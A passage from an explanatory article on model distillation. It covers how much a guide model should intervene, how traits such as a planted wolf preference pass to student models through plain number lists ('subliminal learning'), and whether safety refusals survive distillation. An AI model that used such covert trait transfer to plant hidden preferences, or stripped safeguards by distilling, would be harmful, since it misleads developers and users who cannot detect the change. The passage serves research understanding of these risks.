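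The right amount of guidance also depends on the student. After 120 updates, a mathematics student that started from a base model scored 20.8% with frequent takeovers and 14.5% without them, though both runs finished near 22%. A programming student that had already been fine-tuned scored 33.9% without takeovers, 35.0% when the guide wrote 2.8% of the tokens, and 28.1% when the guide wrote about half.

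### Hidden traits

Students can pick up a guide's habits along with its skills. Some habits are easy to see, such as the authoritative tone that LLaMA learned from ChatGPT. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that traits can also pass through text that shows no sign of them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals:

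1. They told a guide that it loved wolves, for example, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a student on these examples without telling it about wolves.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training on the numbers raised this to as much as 50.4%.

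Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from one model to another mainly when both had the same base. Nief and colleagues used copies of one model as guide and student, and found that traits passed with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not with Llama 3.1. An open student should therefore face little risk of picking up traits from an unrelated closed guide. The risk is greater when a company distils one of its models into another that shares its base.

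Even with a shared base, the effect was fragile. When the researchers tested the student without the standard instruction used in training, which introduced it as Qwen, it mentioned wolves in only about 13% of answers. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices. With LoRA, the effect varied with the rank of these matrices, which limits how much they can change the model. Wolves appeared in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256.

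The effect can still be harmful, because LoRA is a common way to train small models that takes little compute, and some conditions made the effect much stronger. When the standard instruction introduced the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing, wolves appeared in up to 97.9% of answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026) reports that a student may acquire not only the guide's trait but also related ones, so a test for the original trait alone could miss a change.

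### Whether safeguards pass to the student

In February 2026, Anthropic warned that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, but it gave no test results. In the older False Promise study, Gudibande and colleagues found that some safe behaviour can survive. LLaMA's output became less toxic as they trained it on more of ChatGPT's answers, because it learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does.

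That result is compatible with Anthropic's claim. Avoiding toxic language is much easier than reliably refusing to help someone build a biological weapon. The training data were also mostly broad conversations, which gave LLaMA examples of ChatGPT declining requests. A student trained only on programming solutions has no such examples to copy, and a developer may discard refusals as failed answers. The campaigns that Anthropic described mostly sought such technical skills, so its claim is plausible for them.

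The student's developer can also choose which restrictions to teach. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

Other safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests before the guide answers, are separate from the guide model. A student cannot learn these by copying answers, so its developer has to build replacements. To check the student's own behaviour, the developer can give it the same harmful requests before and after distillation and compare how often it refuses.
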